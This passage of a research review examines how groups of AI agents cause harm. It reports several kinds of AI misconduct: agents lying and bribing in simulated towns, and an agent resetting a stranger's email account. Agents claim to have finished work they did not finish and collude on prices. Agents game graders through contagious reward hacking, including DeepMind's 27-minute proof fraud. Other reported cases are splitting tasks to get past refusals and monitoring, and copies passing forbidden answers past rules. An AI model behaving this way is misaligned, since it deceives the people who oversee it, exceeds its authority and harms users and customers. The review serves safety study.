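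Crime counts also leave out lying. Akkil and colleagues had a language model flag possible deception and then checked each case against the town's records. The crime-free Claude town had the most confirmed cases, 18, in which an agent begged others for credits and said it had none when it did. That count overstates the amount of lying, since one plea sent to five agents counts as five cases. Agents in the Grok town made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes, but across all five towns only two vote deals and no bribes went through.

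Akkil and colleagues report that each town ended in broadly the same way every time they ran it, but their numbers come from one run per town. They used cheaper models than each company's best and do not claim to rank them, although the headline of Angelo (2026), a report in *Fortune*, called Claude "the safest". The crime counts are also uncertain, because Akkil and colleagues list 237 violations for the mixed town, while the company's report gives 352.

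### Agents with real tools

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, studied six OpenClaw agents that could damage real systems, unlike agents that commit arson in a simulation. Each had its own virtual machine, storage, an email account and access to the chat service Discord, where it could talk to its owner, other people and in some cases other agents. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers talked to the agents, and many of them tried to make the agents misbehave.

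In one case, a researcher who didn't own the agent Ash asked it to keep a made-up password secret, and later to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. Under pressure, it suggested resetting the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. It asked the researcher, who had no authority over the account, to confirm, and then went ahead. Ash lost access to its mail, and it had not properly checked that the secret was gone. Nobody involved was trying to destroy the owner's email setup, and Ash reset the account because it was trying to help the wrong person.

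Shapira and colleagues describe eleven such cases. Agents obeyed strangers, leaked private information and reported finishing jobs they had not finished. Agents also passed unsafe practices and defamatory claims about people to one another. These failures are closer to real harm than anything in the simulated towns, because the agents could run commands and send email to people outside the experiment.

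When nobody prompted them, though, the agents did very little. OpenClaw let them schedule their own work, but they rarely did so and usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act on their own. People started most of the actions in the study. The team also ignored OpenClaw's security advice to keep untrusted people from messaging an agent directly. Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to show that such failures exist, not to estimate how often they happen.

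### How often does harm arise?

Nobody can yet say how often agents left to themselves cause harm. To calculate a rate for Moltbook, researchers would need to know how many agents read a malicious post, how many of those followed its instructions, and what damage resulted. 10a Labs measured how common such posts were, and Zenity Labs showed that at least some agents act on what they read. The simulated towns have complete logs, but their designers chose which temptations the agents faced. *Agents of Chaos* studied agents with real tools, but its researchers were deliberately looking for failures.

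These settings may also understate what a group could do. Neither the agents on Moltbook nor the towns as a whole had a shared task, so the agents had little to gain by coordinating. A group with a common goal and a strong reason to reach it could behave quite differently. The studies covered days or weeks, and developers have since released much more capable models.

Even a reliable average rate could mislead, because harm was only sometimes concentrated in a few accounts. Two of the ten agents in the mixed town committed 91 per cent of its violations, and two accounts on Moltbook posted thousands of spam messages in a day. But 10a Labs also found 112 posts with cryptocurrency scam links that came from 112 different accounts. Where a few agents cause most of the harm, a group's risk depends heavily on whether it contains one of them and whether someone can remove it. According to Li, four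 accounts had written about a third of the comments on Moltbook, but their share of activity fell to 0.5 per cent after the platform intervened.

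## How can agents that each behave acceptably cause harm together?

Some safety properties carry over from single agents to a group. If no agent deletes a file, the group never deletes one either, because a group acts only through its members. Other properties don't, such as staying within a server's capacity, since every agent may send a modest number of requests while the total is more than the server can handle. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that putting safe agents together doesn't guarantee a safe group, even when one organisation controls all of them.

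Agents that each behave acceptably can cause harm together when the outcome depends on several of them at once. For example, the load on a server is the sum of all the agents' requests, and whether a price cut pays depends on how rivals respond. A second opinion adds little if the second agent makes the same mistakes as the first, and two abilities that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Harm can therefore arise through feedback, tacit collusion on prices, correlated errors, or a combination of abilities that are each permitted.

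### Failures and risk factors

Hammond and colleagues sort group failures by the agents' goals and whether the agents should cooperate. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but interfere with one another. In conflict, they have different goals and fail to cooperate. In collusion, they cooperate where they should compete.

Anthropic gave agents in a shared codebase slightly different instructions, such as to convert it to different programming languages. Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the agents tried to shut one another down and sometimes escalated to self-replicating malware. Anderson wrote the post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems.

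Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors that can lead to these failures, largely whatever the agents want.

| Risk factor | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something that others don't | A supplier's agent learns the buyer's budget and raises its price |
| Network effects | A small change affects the whole group | Copies of one model share a flaw |
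| Selection pressures | Training or competition rewards bad behaviour | Agents trained to resist exploitation start to exploit others |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to one another in a loop | Repeated requests overload a server |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make promises that others believe | Each fishing boat expects the others to ignore the whale warning |
| Emergent agency | Harmless parts combine into new abilities or goals | One agent reads private records and another emails them out |
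| Multi-agent security | Groups give attackers new openings | Hackers split an attack into innocent-looking jobs |

An overloaded server is a case of miscoordination, and high prices are a case of collusion. Correlated errors and dangerous combinations can occur whether or not the agents share a goal.

### Feedback

Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a minute and a group of agents sends it 90. A one-minute fault makes the server drop 50 of those requests. To improve its chances, each agent sends each of its own dropped requests twice in the following minute.

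| Minute | New requests | Repeats | Load | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 90 | 0 | 90 | 50 |
| 1 | 90 | 100 | 190 | 90 |
| 2 | 90 | 180 | 270 | 170 |
| 3 | 90 | 340 | 430 | 330 |

The server works perfectly from minute 1 onwards, but the overload keeps growing. When the load L is above 100, the next minute's load is

90 + 2 × (L − 100)

A load of exactly 110 stays constant, a higher load keeps rising, and a lower one falls back to normal. After a fault that dropped 9 requests, the load would return to normal within a few minutes (108, 106, 102, 94, 90), but after one that dropped 11, it would grow without limit. So a company could test its agents with a small fault, see the server recover, and wrongly conclude that the system was stable.

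Each agent here behaves reasonably. For a single agent with a server to itself, sending a dropped request twice is sensible and adds almost no load. If the agents sent each dropped request only once, the load would peak at 140 and then fall by 10 a minute back to 90. But an agent that has access only to its own requests cannot detect that its rule is causing the problem.

A similar loop occurred during the flash crash of 6 May 2010. According to a joint report published that September by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 share-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume,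 so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their net holdings by only about 200. An automatic five-second pause in trading then stopped the fall in the futures market, and prices began to recover.

Selling in proportion to volume is reasonable when high volume means many buyers. On that afternoon, much of the volume came from programs passing the same contracts around. *The Flash Crash*, a 2017 paper by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, compared high-frequency traders' behaviour that day with the three days before. The traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell, so behaviour that had been harmless on the earlier days helped to make the crash worse. The crash isn't a pure example, though, because not everyone behaved acceptably. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to placing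 large orders that he meant to cancel, and US prosecutors said his orders had contributed to the crash.

Language-model agents can also overload a shared resource when they know the limit. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, gave five agents a server with 20 units of computing power per round. Each agent could ask for between 2 and 8 units. If the requests came to more than 20, each agent received

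its request × (20 ÷ total requests)²

If all five agents ask for 4 units of computing power, each gets 4. If one asks for 8 instead, it gets about 5.6 and the others get 2.8 each. An agent gets the most by asking for 8, whatever the others do, but if all five ask for 8, each gets only 2.

The agents received a report on the shortage after every round, but some still refused to cut their requests. Telling them to put the server's limit ahead of their own work reduced the waste but didn't end it. In every version, Huang and colleagues also told each agent to do its own task as well as possible, which is a normal instruction but puts the agents in competition with each other.

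The share of harmful agents that a group can withstand can depend on the group's size. *WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a financial market in which some agents spread harmful messages and all agents reacted to messages and prices. With 100 agents, the market had an even chance of collapse when 4.7 per cent of them (about 5) were harmful. With 2,000 agents, the figure was 2.2 per cent (44 agents). This suggests that a safety margin measured in a small group may be wrong for a large one. Because the simulation included harmful agents from the start, it isn't evidence that well-behaved agents cause crashes.

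### Prices that rise without an agreement

Sellers can collude tacitly, without talking, when each keeps its price high because it expects the others to retaliate against a cut. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a market with four sellers for an experiment, and the profits in that market show why this can work. If all four charge 2.05, the price that maximises their joint profit, each earns 0.20 per period. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34. But if the others retaliate and all four end up competing fully, the price falls to 1.33 and each earns 0.08.

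Cutting its price earns the seller an extra 0.14 once. If rivals respond by competing fully, the seller earns 0.12 less per period than before the cut, so two periods of retaliation make the cut unprofitable. An agent instructed only to maximise its own long-run profit, which is a legal instruction, may therefore learn to keep its price high.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple programs can learn this by trial and error. They used Q-learning, a method from before the era of language models. The program keeps a table with an estimated value for each price it could charge after each recent history of prices. After every period it updates one entry:

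new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit now + δ × best value next period)

Here α sets how fast the program learns and δ sets how much weight it gives future profit. The program usually charges the price with the highest value and occasionally tries one at random. When a random price cut brings in a large profit now but leads to a history in which the rival also charges less, the second term lowers the value of cutting the price. Over hundreds of thousands of periods, the programs settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below the monopoly level. If one program cut its price, the other responded by charging less for a limited time, and then both gradually raised their prices again.

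Calvano and colleagues stress that high prices alone don't prove collusion. In an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, algorithms with no memory, which couldn't punish rivals, kept output even lower than those with memory. The algorithms without memory had probably failed to learn the best strategy. Other economists have since argued that insufficient exploration can explain some of the apparent collusion among Q-learners. Whether high prices come from collusion or a failure to learn makes no immediate difference to customers, but it matters for predicting whether those prices will last, because a seller has a reason to fix a mistake but not a profitable arrangement.

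Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with agents running GPT-4. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit and let it keep notes on its plans and insights. Prices rose above the competitive level within a few dozen periods, and harmless-looking changes to the prompt affected how far they rose. Many of the notes included concerns about price wars. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish and colleagues then implanted such concerns in the agents' reasoning, and prices went up. This is better evidence than the notes alone that the concerns contributed to higher prices, since a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

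Newer experiments give a more mixed picture. Lee ran markets with the cheapest model from each of four companies and measured collusion as

(average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

When all four sellers used the same model, Claude sellers captured 79 per cent of the extra profit, Gemini sellers 72 per cent and DeepSeek sellers 24 per cent. GPT sellers captured none, but their customers were no better off, because prices drifted above even the monopoly level and drove buyers away. A group can evidently harm its customers without colluding successfully.

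Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that collusion is less likely in real markets, where sellers differ. Their main experiments used the model DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers in the market | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one that cares only about the present | 10% |
| Two patient agents, one with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
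| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience or information clearly weaken collusion, and so does adding sellers beyond three. But mixing different models doesn't reliably weaken it. Lee found that mixed markets with Gemini sellers were more collusive than markets where all the sellers used the same one of those models, because Gemini opened with a high price and the others priced just below it. Gemini then earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, so the seller that pushes prices up may not be the one that profits. In settled markets, Gemini responded to a new price cut by lowering its own price only about one time in five, which is much weaker retaliation than the textbook account of collusion requires.

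How a firm sets up its agents can matter as much as which model it uses. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied markets for identical goods, where every buyer goes to the cheapest seller and theory predicts prices near cost. Prices did settle near cost with most conventional learning programs, and with language-model agents that received summaries of their own profits and revised their pricing every 25 periods. Language-model agents that saw the full history of everyone's prices and set a new price every period kept prices high. An inspector who read only the prompts and checked which model each seller used could easily miss this difference in setup.

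A firm can't rely on telling its agents not to collude. Keppo and colleagues found that a simple instruction worked on agents running GPT-5-mini. But Lee describes an experiment, reported in *Institutional AI* (2026), in which a ban in the prompt failed to stop agents from dividing up a market, while outside enforcement reduced the collusion. These results don't contradict each other, because the two experiments used different markets and models.

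Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations, because firms have used language models for pricing too recently to leave much public data. The German petrol stations are still the best evidence from a real market, though they used older software. Margins did not rise where only one of two local competitors had adopted it, as we would expect if the harm came from the interaction between pricing programs. Such pricing may not be illegal, since competition law generally requires an agreement.

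### Copies that fail together

Suppose five agents check a piece of work, and each misses 10 per cent of serious errors. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss the same error one time in 100,000. If they are copies that always make the same mistakes, they all miss it one time in ten, and the other four checks add nothing to the first. Even if they behave like copies only a fifth of the time and independently otherwise, they all miss an error about one time in 50, which is roughly 2,000 times as often as fully independent agents would.

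Reid and colleagues' 2025 guide calls this monoculture collapse. Testing agents one at a time can confirm that each has an acceptable error rate, but it won't show whether they fail at the same time.

The naming game offers some evidence that copies act alike, since agents running Llama 3.1 almost always repeated a pick that had just matched. But picking a letter is much simpler than checking someone's work, and copies with different instructions or information will be less alike. The calculation above shows why overlap matters, but the amount in a real group has to be measured case by case.

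Agents may also fail together because they see the same misleading information. Huang and colleagues built a chain of five agents to choose a medical treatment. One agent recommended the correct plan, and another, in the role of a biased senior doctor, recommended a wrong one. An auditor and a summariser came next. When their prompts didn't mention the doctor's standing, the chain chose the correct plan in all ten runs. It chose the wrong plan in all ten when the prompts described the doctor as highly experienced, even though they also included a warning that authorities can be wrong. A company running such a chain would believe the auditor and the summariser were independent safeguards, but the same sentence in their prompts made both fail.

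Anderson worries about a more dangerous version, in which agents that behave well in most settings share a trigger for bad behaviour. Many copies might work in the same codebase or read the same popular website, and something in it could trigger them all at once. Bad behaviour can also spread from one agent to another, as cheating does. Either way, a developer could show that its agents have no lasting hidden goal and still face a sudden failure across thousands of them. Anderson therefore recommends monitoring a group with a different model, ideally from a different family, which is less likely to share the flaw.

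### Harm from permitted parts

An agent that can read customer records but can't contact anyone outside the company can't leak the records alone, and nor can an agent that can send email but has no access to them. If the two can exchange messages, the first can pass the records to the second, which can email them outside the company.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) contains a formal proof of the general point. Let A be the ability to read the records, B the ability to send email, and C a leak, with the rule

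A and B → C

Reaching C requires both A and B. One agent has only A and the other has only B, so neither can reach C alone, but together they can. If A were enough, the first agent would already be unsafe, and testing it could reveal that. This deliberately small example shows that checking agents one by one can't guarantee that a combination is safe, however good the checks are. The proof doesn't establish how often dangerous combinations occur, and a company that controls both agents can block the link between them.

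Criminals have already used this weakness. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude for a cyber espionage campaign. The hackers had Claude break the work into tasks that looked harmless, then gave these to other Claude agents. Because each agent saw only its own task, the campaign got past the model's refusals and Anthropic's monitoring. The intention to harm came from people in this case, but the agents' individual good behaviour did not prevent the campaign.

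Anderson bases the argument on GTG-1002 and two other incidents, the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face and a British government test in which copies of Claude Mythos 5 pressured an open-source maintainer to accept malware. The other two are weaker examples of acceptable agents doing harm together, since many of the agents were individually breaking rules. Anderson says that the OpenAI agents probably found one another only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. Being in a group made them more capable, because agents used exploits that others had shared.

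Groups don't always have that advantage. Anderson cites a test by Anthropic in which coordinated agents and independent agents found similar numbers of software vulnerabilities for the same amount of computation. Independent agents can do well when each flaw is confined to one piece of code. Coordination should help more when an attack has to link flaws from several places or move faster than the defenders.

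Anderson also predicts that groups that go wrong will tend to have more ambitious goals than their members, because an agent with a modest goal has less need to recruit help. This is speculative, and Anderson acknowledges that the evidence is mixed. The OpenAI agents stuck to the modest goal of getting the answers to their test.

Rules for sharing resources can also permit actions that cause harm in combination. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, three agents each needed 10 hours on one processor, but only 20 hours were available at a low price. An agent that finished a stage of its job could move one other agent to the front of the queue. In four of six runs, agent A moved agent C ahead of agent B, and C often did the same for A. When the move was free, A and C tended to use up all 20 cheap hours, and B couldn't afford to finish. A charge of $80 per move made this less common.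 All the moves were within the rules, but such behaviour isn't always innocent, as A sometimes described C as an ally and once called the disruption to its competitors a benefit.

### How much depends on the group?

Huang and colleagues tested fifteen risks in all. The first row below adds their own test of price collusion, and the other rows give results from experiments not described above.

| Test | Result |
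|---|---|
| Three sellers set prices and can send one another messages | Prices rose or stayed high in 4 of 15 runs |
| Agents receive an ambiguous request | One agent alone always asked for clarification; groups never did |
| One agent passes information to another but also wants a high score for itself | 72 of 128 reports were false |
| Three agents choose tasks, two of which pay badly | The group left work undone in 3 of 3 runs |
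| Seven agents that trust popular sources outnumber three careful ones | The final verdict was wrong in 6 of 10 runs |
| Three agents in turn rewrite a technical report as an advertisement | Average distortion of 5.7 to 7.3 on a scale of 1 to 10 |
| Two agents try to pass a secret number past a monitor | They failed in 10 of 10 runs |

The test with ambiguous requests is the most convincing evidence of a risk that depends on the group, because it compares the group with the same model working alone. When asked to plan a trip to "Springfield", a name many towns share, GPT-4o alone asked which one the user meant. In a chain of agents, the planning agent picked a town without asking and passed its plan to the booking agents. Its role was to turn requests into plans, and nobody had told it to ask questions.

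Other results in the table are weaker evidence about groups. An agent that lies to others to raise its own score is misbehaving individually. The news experiment gave most of the agents poor sources, so a wrong majority was part of the design. The experiments were also small, with as few as three runs per condition, and several used GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, which are now old. Newer models may ask more questions. They may also be better at passing secret messages, so the reassuring result in the last row could be out of date as well.

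### Are these just ordinary failures?

A sceptic could say that none of this is peculiar to AI. Engineers dealt with floods of repeated requests long before language models existed, usually by limiting the repeats and spacing them out. The programs in the flash crash were simple, and human shopkeepers can keep prices high without an agreement. Committees defer to confident senior members, and spies have long split up work so that no helper sees the whole plan. Hammond and colleagues themselves say their seven risk factors are not specific to AI.

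The sceptic is right about the causes, which is partly good news because familiar remedies can work. A charge for jumping the queue reduced the monopoly. In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, three agents with conflicting cultural values struggled to agree on a plan for a festival. When the agent that summarised their discussion also suggested compromises, all three runs reached agreement.

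But AI agents change how these failures happen. Q-learning programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to finish learning, while language-model agents raised prices within a few dozen. A company can also run a thousand copies of the same agent, which no employer could do with a human worker. And an engineer can find the line of code that repeats a dropped request, but a language model's tendency to keep prices high isn't written down anywhere, and small changes in its prompt or data can affect it.

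Training can create such tendencies by accident. In Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses, Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anderson reports that Anthropic traced this behaviour to training on business tasks and training to resist exploitation by other agents, and that it disappeared when the company left this training out of a later model, Claude Opus 4.8.

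The comparison with ordinary failures also gives reason for concern, because those failures stay manageable only when someone steps in to control them. The pause that stopped the fall in 2010 worked because the exchange could see all the trading in its market and had the power to halt it. No one can see everything a group of agents does on the open internet and halt it in the same way.

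## How does rule-breaking start and spread among agents?

Agents that keep prices high or overload a server may be following their instructions exactly, but agents also break explicit rules in their instructions. Three studies from the autumn of 2026 examined how this happens in groups. In one, most agents cheated after seeing a teammate cheat successfully. In another, copies of a model gave one another forbidden answers although they had no way to agree on a meeting place. In the third, at Google DeepMind, about a quarter of the agents refused to cheat and raised the alarm, but they failed to stop the cheating.

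Much of this rule-breaking was reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task.

### Where the first cheat comes from

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with tests they could run on their code. One test for each problem had the wrong expected answer, so no honest solution could pass them all. For example, if the expected answer to 2 + 2 was 5, an agent could cheat by writing a program that added correctly except that it returned 5 for 2 + 2. Vaid instructed agents not to cheat like this, and to write "ABORT" and explain why if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could therefore either report the fault or submit correct code and fail.

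Vaid ran 17 experiments and fixed the predictions, sample size and analysis of each before it began. Most of the agents ran one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. The total of 20,111 agents counts each agent once for every round it worked, so there were fewer separate agents.

Seven per cent of the agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record, a file that would list each teammate's code after every round. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent cheated. They had nothing to copy, so contagion can't explain the increase.

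The first cheats came from one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that a submission is labelled accepted when its code passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave lone agents this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the instructions of team agents with an empty record, 4 of 68 cheated. Being in a team therefore had little to do with these first cheats.

Vaid describes this cheating as spontaneous, and nobody did tell the agents to cheat. But cheating was the only way to get their work accepted, and their instructions included the requirements for acceptance. Most real tasks have an honest way to pass, so 33 per cent is not an estimate of how often agents cheat at work. In a separate experiment, cheating rose from zero when the record was empty to 14 per cent when it showed six honest teammates whose code had failed.

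Agents can also start cheating during training. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four small open models on hard coding tasks and rewarded them whenever a flawed grader passed their code. The models had already learned from documents about the testing environment how such a grader could be fooled. All four began to cheat, although their instructions in this version of the experiment never mentioned cheating. They often didn't mention it in their written reasoning either, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed many cases.

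### Permission or a method?

In Vaid's teams, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a cheat labelled "accepted" in the shared record, compared with 4 per cent of agents whose record contained only honest work. In a later experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, and one led to nearly as much cheating as three.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
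| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

An accepted cheat could spread for two reasons. Other agents may take it as a sign that the rule doesn't really apply, just as people who see litter on a pavement may conclude that littering is tolerated. They can also copy its working code, which is useful to an agent that has failed the same test several times.

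To separate the two, Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only what was recorded about it. The odds of copying were about 22 times as high when the cheat was labelled "accepted" as when it was labelled as rejected, its acceptance was recorded as reversed, or it had no label. Adding one line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. Agents also often cited the acceptance in their reasoning, but the label experiments are stronger evidence that a kind of permission matters.

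Most agents also copied a cheat that the record labelled rejected, so permission doesn't fully explain the copying. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. The rejected code stayed where other agents could read it, and Vaid did not test whether deleting it would have helped.

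Hu and colleagues found that agents may copy a method even from work on other problems. They gave models without the cheating training reference code that the cheaters had written for different tasks. With ten examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro used one kind of cheat, which looked like ordinary reusable test setup, in 77 per cent of its submissions. A bare command that ended the test early spread much less, and Hu and colleagues suggest that it looked irrelevant to the task. A cheat that resembles good practice is presumably also harder for a human reviewer to spot.

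### How far a cheat travels

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours' previous round. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating among the rest rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

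Cheating rose over time and clustered around earlier cheats, which suggests contagion. But Vaid planted only one cheat per network, so the agents' own behaviour determined who else had a cheating neighbour. Part of the gap between 44 and 2 per cent may come from conditions that neighbours shared, such as a problem that was easy to cheat on. The team experiments, in which Vaid controlled what each agent saw, are better evidence of cause and effect.

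Agents sometimes carried the habit of cheating to a new task. Within a single conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had worked on one problem with an accepted cheat in view cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the effect was much smaller, at 39 per cent compared with 32. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. No cheat in the networks was ever labelled accepted, so the agents there may have learned a trick for one problem without learning that the rule was open to question.

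Whether a rare cheat dies out also depends on how hard the honest route is. Hu and colleagues analysed this mathematically, and a simplified version of their reasoning is easy to follow. Suppose that a small share x of the accepted code consists of cheats, and that each new agent reads k accepted examples. It sees a cheat with a probability of about kx. If it copies a cheat it has seen with probability a, and solves the task honestly with probability s, then the share of cheats in the next batch of accepted code is about

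a × k × x ÷ s

Cheating therefore grows when a × k is greater than s. Suppose agents read five examples and copy a cheat one time in ten, so a × k is 0.5. On easy tasks, where 80 per cent of honest attempts succeed, the share of cheats shrinks by more than a third with each step. On hard tasks, where 25 per cent succeed, the share doubles with each step, even though the agents are no more willing to copy.

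The experiments fit this pattern. When Hu and colleagues passed code along a chain of agents, cheating generally became less common as agents added honest solutions. But on tasks that a model usually failed, cheating persisted in several chains after the agent that introduced it had left. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, cheating increased, and comments justifying it became more frequent and more persuasive. Vaid's problems are the extreme case, because passing them honestly was impossible.

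### Twenty-seven minutes at Google DeepMind

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and Hu and colleagues trained theirs. Paglieri, Cross and colleagues at Google DeepMind did neither. They were studying how a large group of agents collaborates on mathematics and didn't expect the cheating.

In *Import AI 472*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark describes how the team gave 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro a set of 71 problems, ranging from simple exercises to unsolved conjectures. The agents wrote proofs in a form that a computer can check. They could post on a public board, send private messages and browse a library of all accepted proofs. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that the system would detect any attempt to bypass verification and give it no credit.

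The run started at 11:18, and by 12:15 the group had genuinely solved 37 problems, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. Then a bug in the grader broke a submission from an agent called prover-theta. While working around it, the agent found a larger flaw that let it turn an unproven conjecture into a trivial statement undetected. Within 27 minutes the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

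The cheat spread through the library, which automatically published each fraudulent proof. Agents looking for good technique studied the proofs and worked out the trick. Later, agents also passed it on in messages. The library played the same role as Vaid's shared record with its "accepted" labels. The cheat appeared when the remaining problems were ones the group had so far failed to solve honestly.

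Clark gives the share of agents in each of four roles. As there were 100 agents, the percentages are also head counts.

| Role | Share | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw despite the rule |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated or refused at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat, and warned others, complained or stopped work |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on proofs and never learned of the flaw |

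The agents that switched to cheating apparently had two reasons. First, they saw fraudulent proofs enter the library without penalty, and one wrote that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". Second, the rules put honest agents at a disadvantage. Each problem closed permanently once the grader accepted a proof, so an agent could spend a long time on a real proof and then lose the problem to a fraudulent proof that took a fraction of the effort.

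### Why the whistleblowers failed

Nobody had told the agents to police one another. Prover-beta examined the library, told three other agents privately that they had been "swindled", and declared in its journal that it would prove nothing more until someone restored integrity. Prover-rho confirmed that the exploit worked, declined to use it, posted a public warning, filed a bug report and quit. Several agents, including some that had cheated, proposed technical fixes.

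None of this stopped the cheating, mostly because the whistleblowers had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise the agent that had submitted it. Their complaints went to a feedback channel that the researchers read only after the run. The boycott probably made little difference either, because an agent can't stop others from cheating on a problem by refusing to work. All the problems were gone in 27 minutes, so most of the group never found out about the cheating.

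Vaid's experiments suggest that the warnings at DeepMind also came too late. After an honest teammate posted the same warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the record left a cheat unlabelled, compared with 82 per cent when the record had labelled it accepted. The DeepMind library had accepted the first fraudulent proofs before anyone could object.

Early warnings can greatly reduce cheating. In teams with one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody spoke up, 12 of 80 after one warning and 2 of 80 after two. In the large networks, warnings kept cheating to 12 per cent after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent without them. Where the warning appeared also mattered. A chat message naming the faulty test and the rule sharply reduced cheating, while an honest agent's note in the record, above its own code, had almost no effect.

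The DeepMind study shows that cheating and organised objections to it can both arise in the same group without a prompt from the researchers. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs. But the shares in the table describe one model, with a faulty grader and a rule that rewarded whoever submitted first, and a group under other rules might divide differently. The study didn't compare the group with agents working alone, so we can't tell whether being in a group made any agent more likely to cheat. One agent, prover-theta, found the flaw by itself. One whistleblower, prover-phi, guessed that the problems were a test of alignment, and some of the good behaviour may have depended on such suspicions.

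### Sharing answers without arranging to meet

The DeepMind agents had a library and a message board, but agents can also break a rule together even when nobody has given them a shared place to communicate. The economist Thomas Schelling asked his students where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if they couldn't communicate beforehand. According to the American Economic Association, many chose the clock at Grand Central Station at noon. A choice that stands out to people who can't communicate is called a Schelling point. Copies of one model should be good at finding such points, because the same things stand out to all of them.

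Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, tested this with a quiz modelled on an incident in which OpenAI's agents used a public wiki as a message board. Between 2 and 128 copies of a model answered the same four questions, each about the share of workers in construction jobs in a different US state. The correct answers were random numbers, so a model couldn't know them from training. For each question, only half the copies had the answer in their private notes.

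All copies can read and write on a shared wiki, but it has no search function or list of pages, so a copy must type a page's exact title to see it. The instructions forbid sharing answers or using anyone else's, and never mention that the other players are copies. In each round, a copy may write on one page and then read one page before it answers. Suppose the question is about Kansas. A copy that has the answer posts it under "Kansas construction occupation share", and a copy that lacks it happens to type the same title, reads the number and submits it.

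Tan and colleagues call each turn taken by a copy that lacks the answer a "chance". The collusion rate is the share of chances in which the copy answers correctly after reading the number in another copy's note. A bigger group has more chances, but that alone doesn't raise the rate.

| Model | 2 copies | 16 copies | 128 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 34% | 73% | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 58% | 87% |
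| Qwen3-4B | 24% | 38% | 46% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 22% | 42% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 3% | 13% |
| Average | 17% | 39% | 56% |

Every model colluded more in its largest group than in its smallest. Much of the increase is simple arithmetic and doesn't require any copy to become more willing to break the rule. Let h be the number of copies that have the answer, and p the probability that any one of them has posted it on the page that a given copy reads. If the copies act independently, the probability that at least one has done so is

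1 − (1 − p)^h

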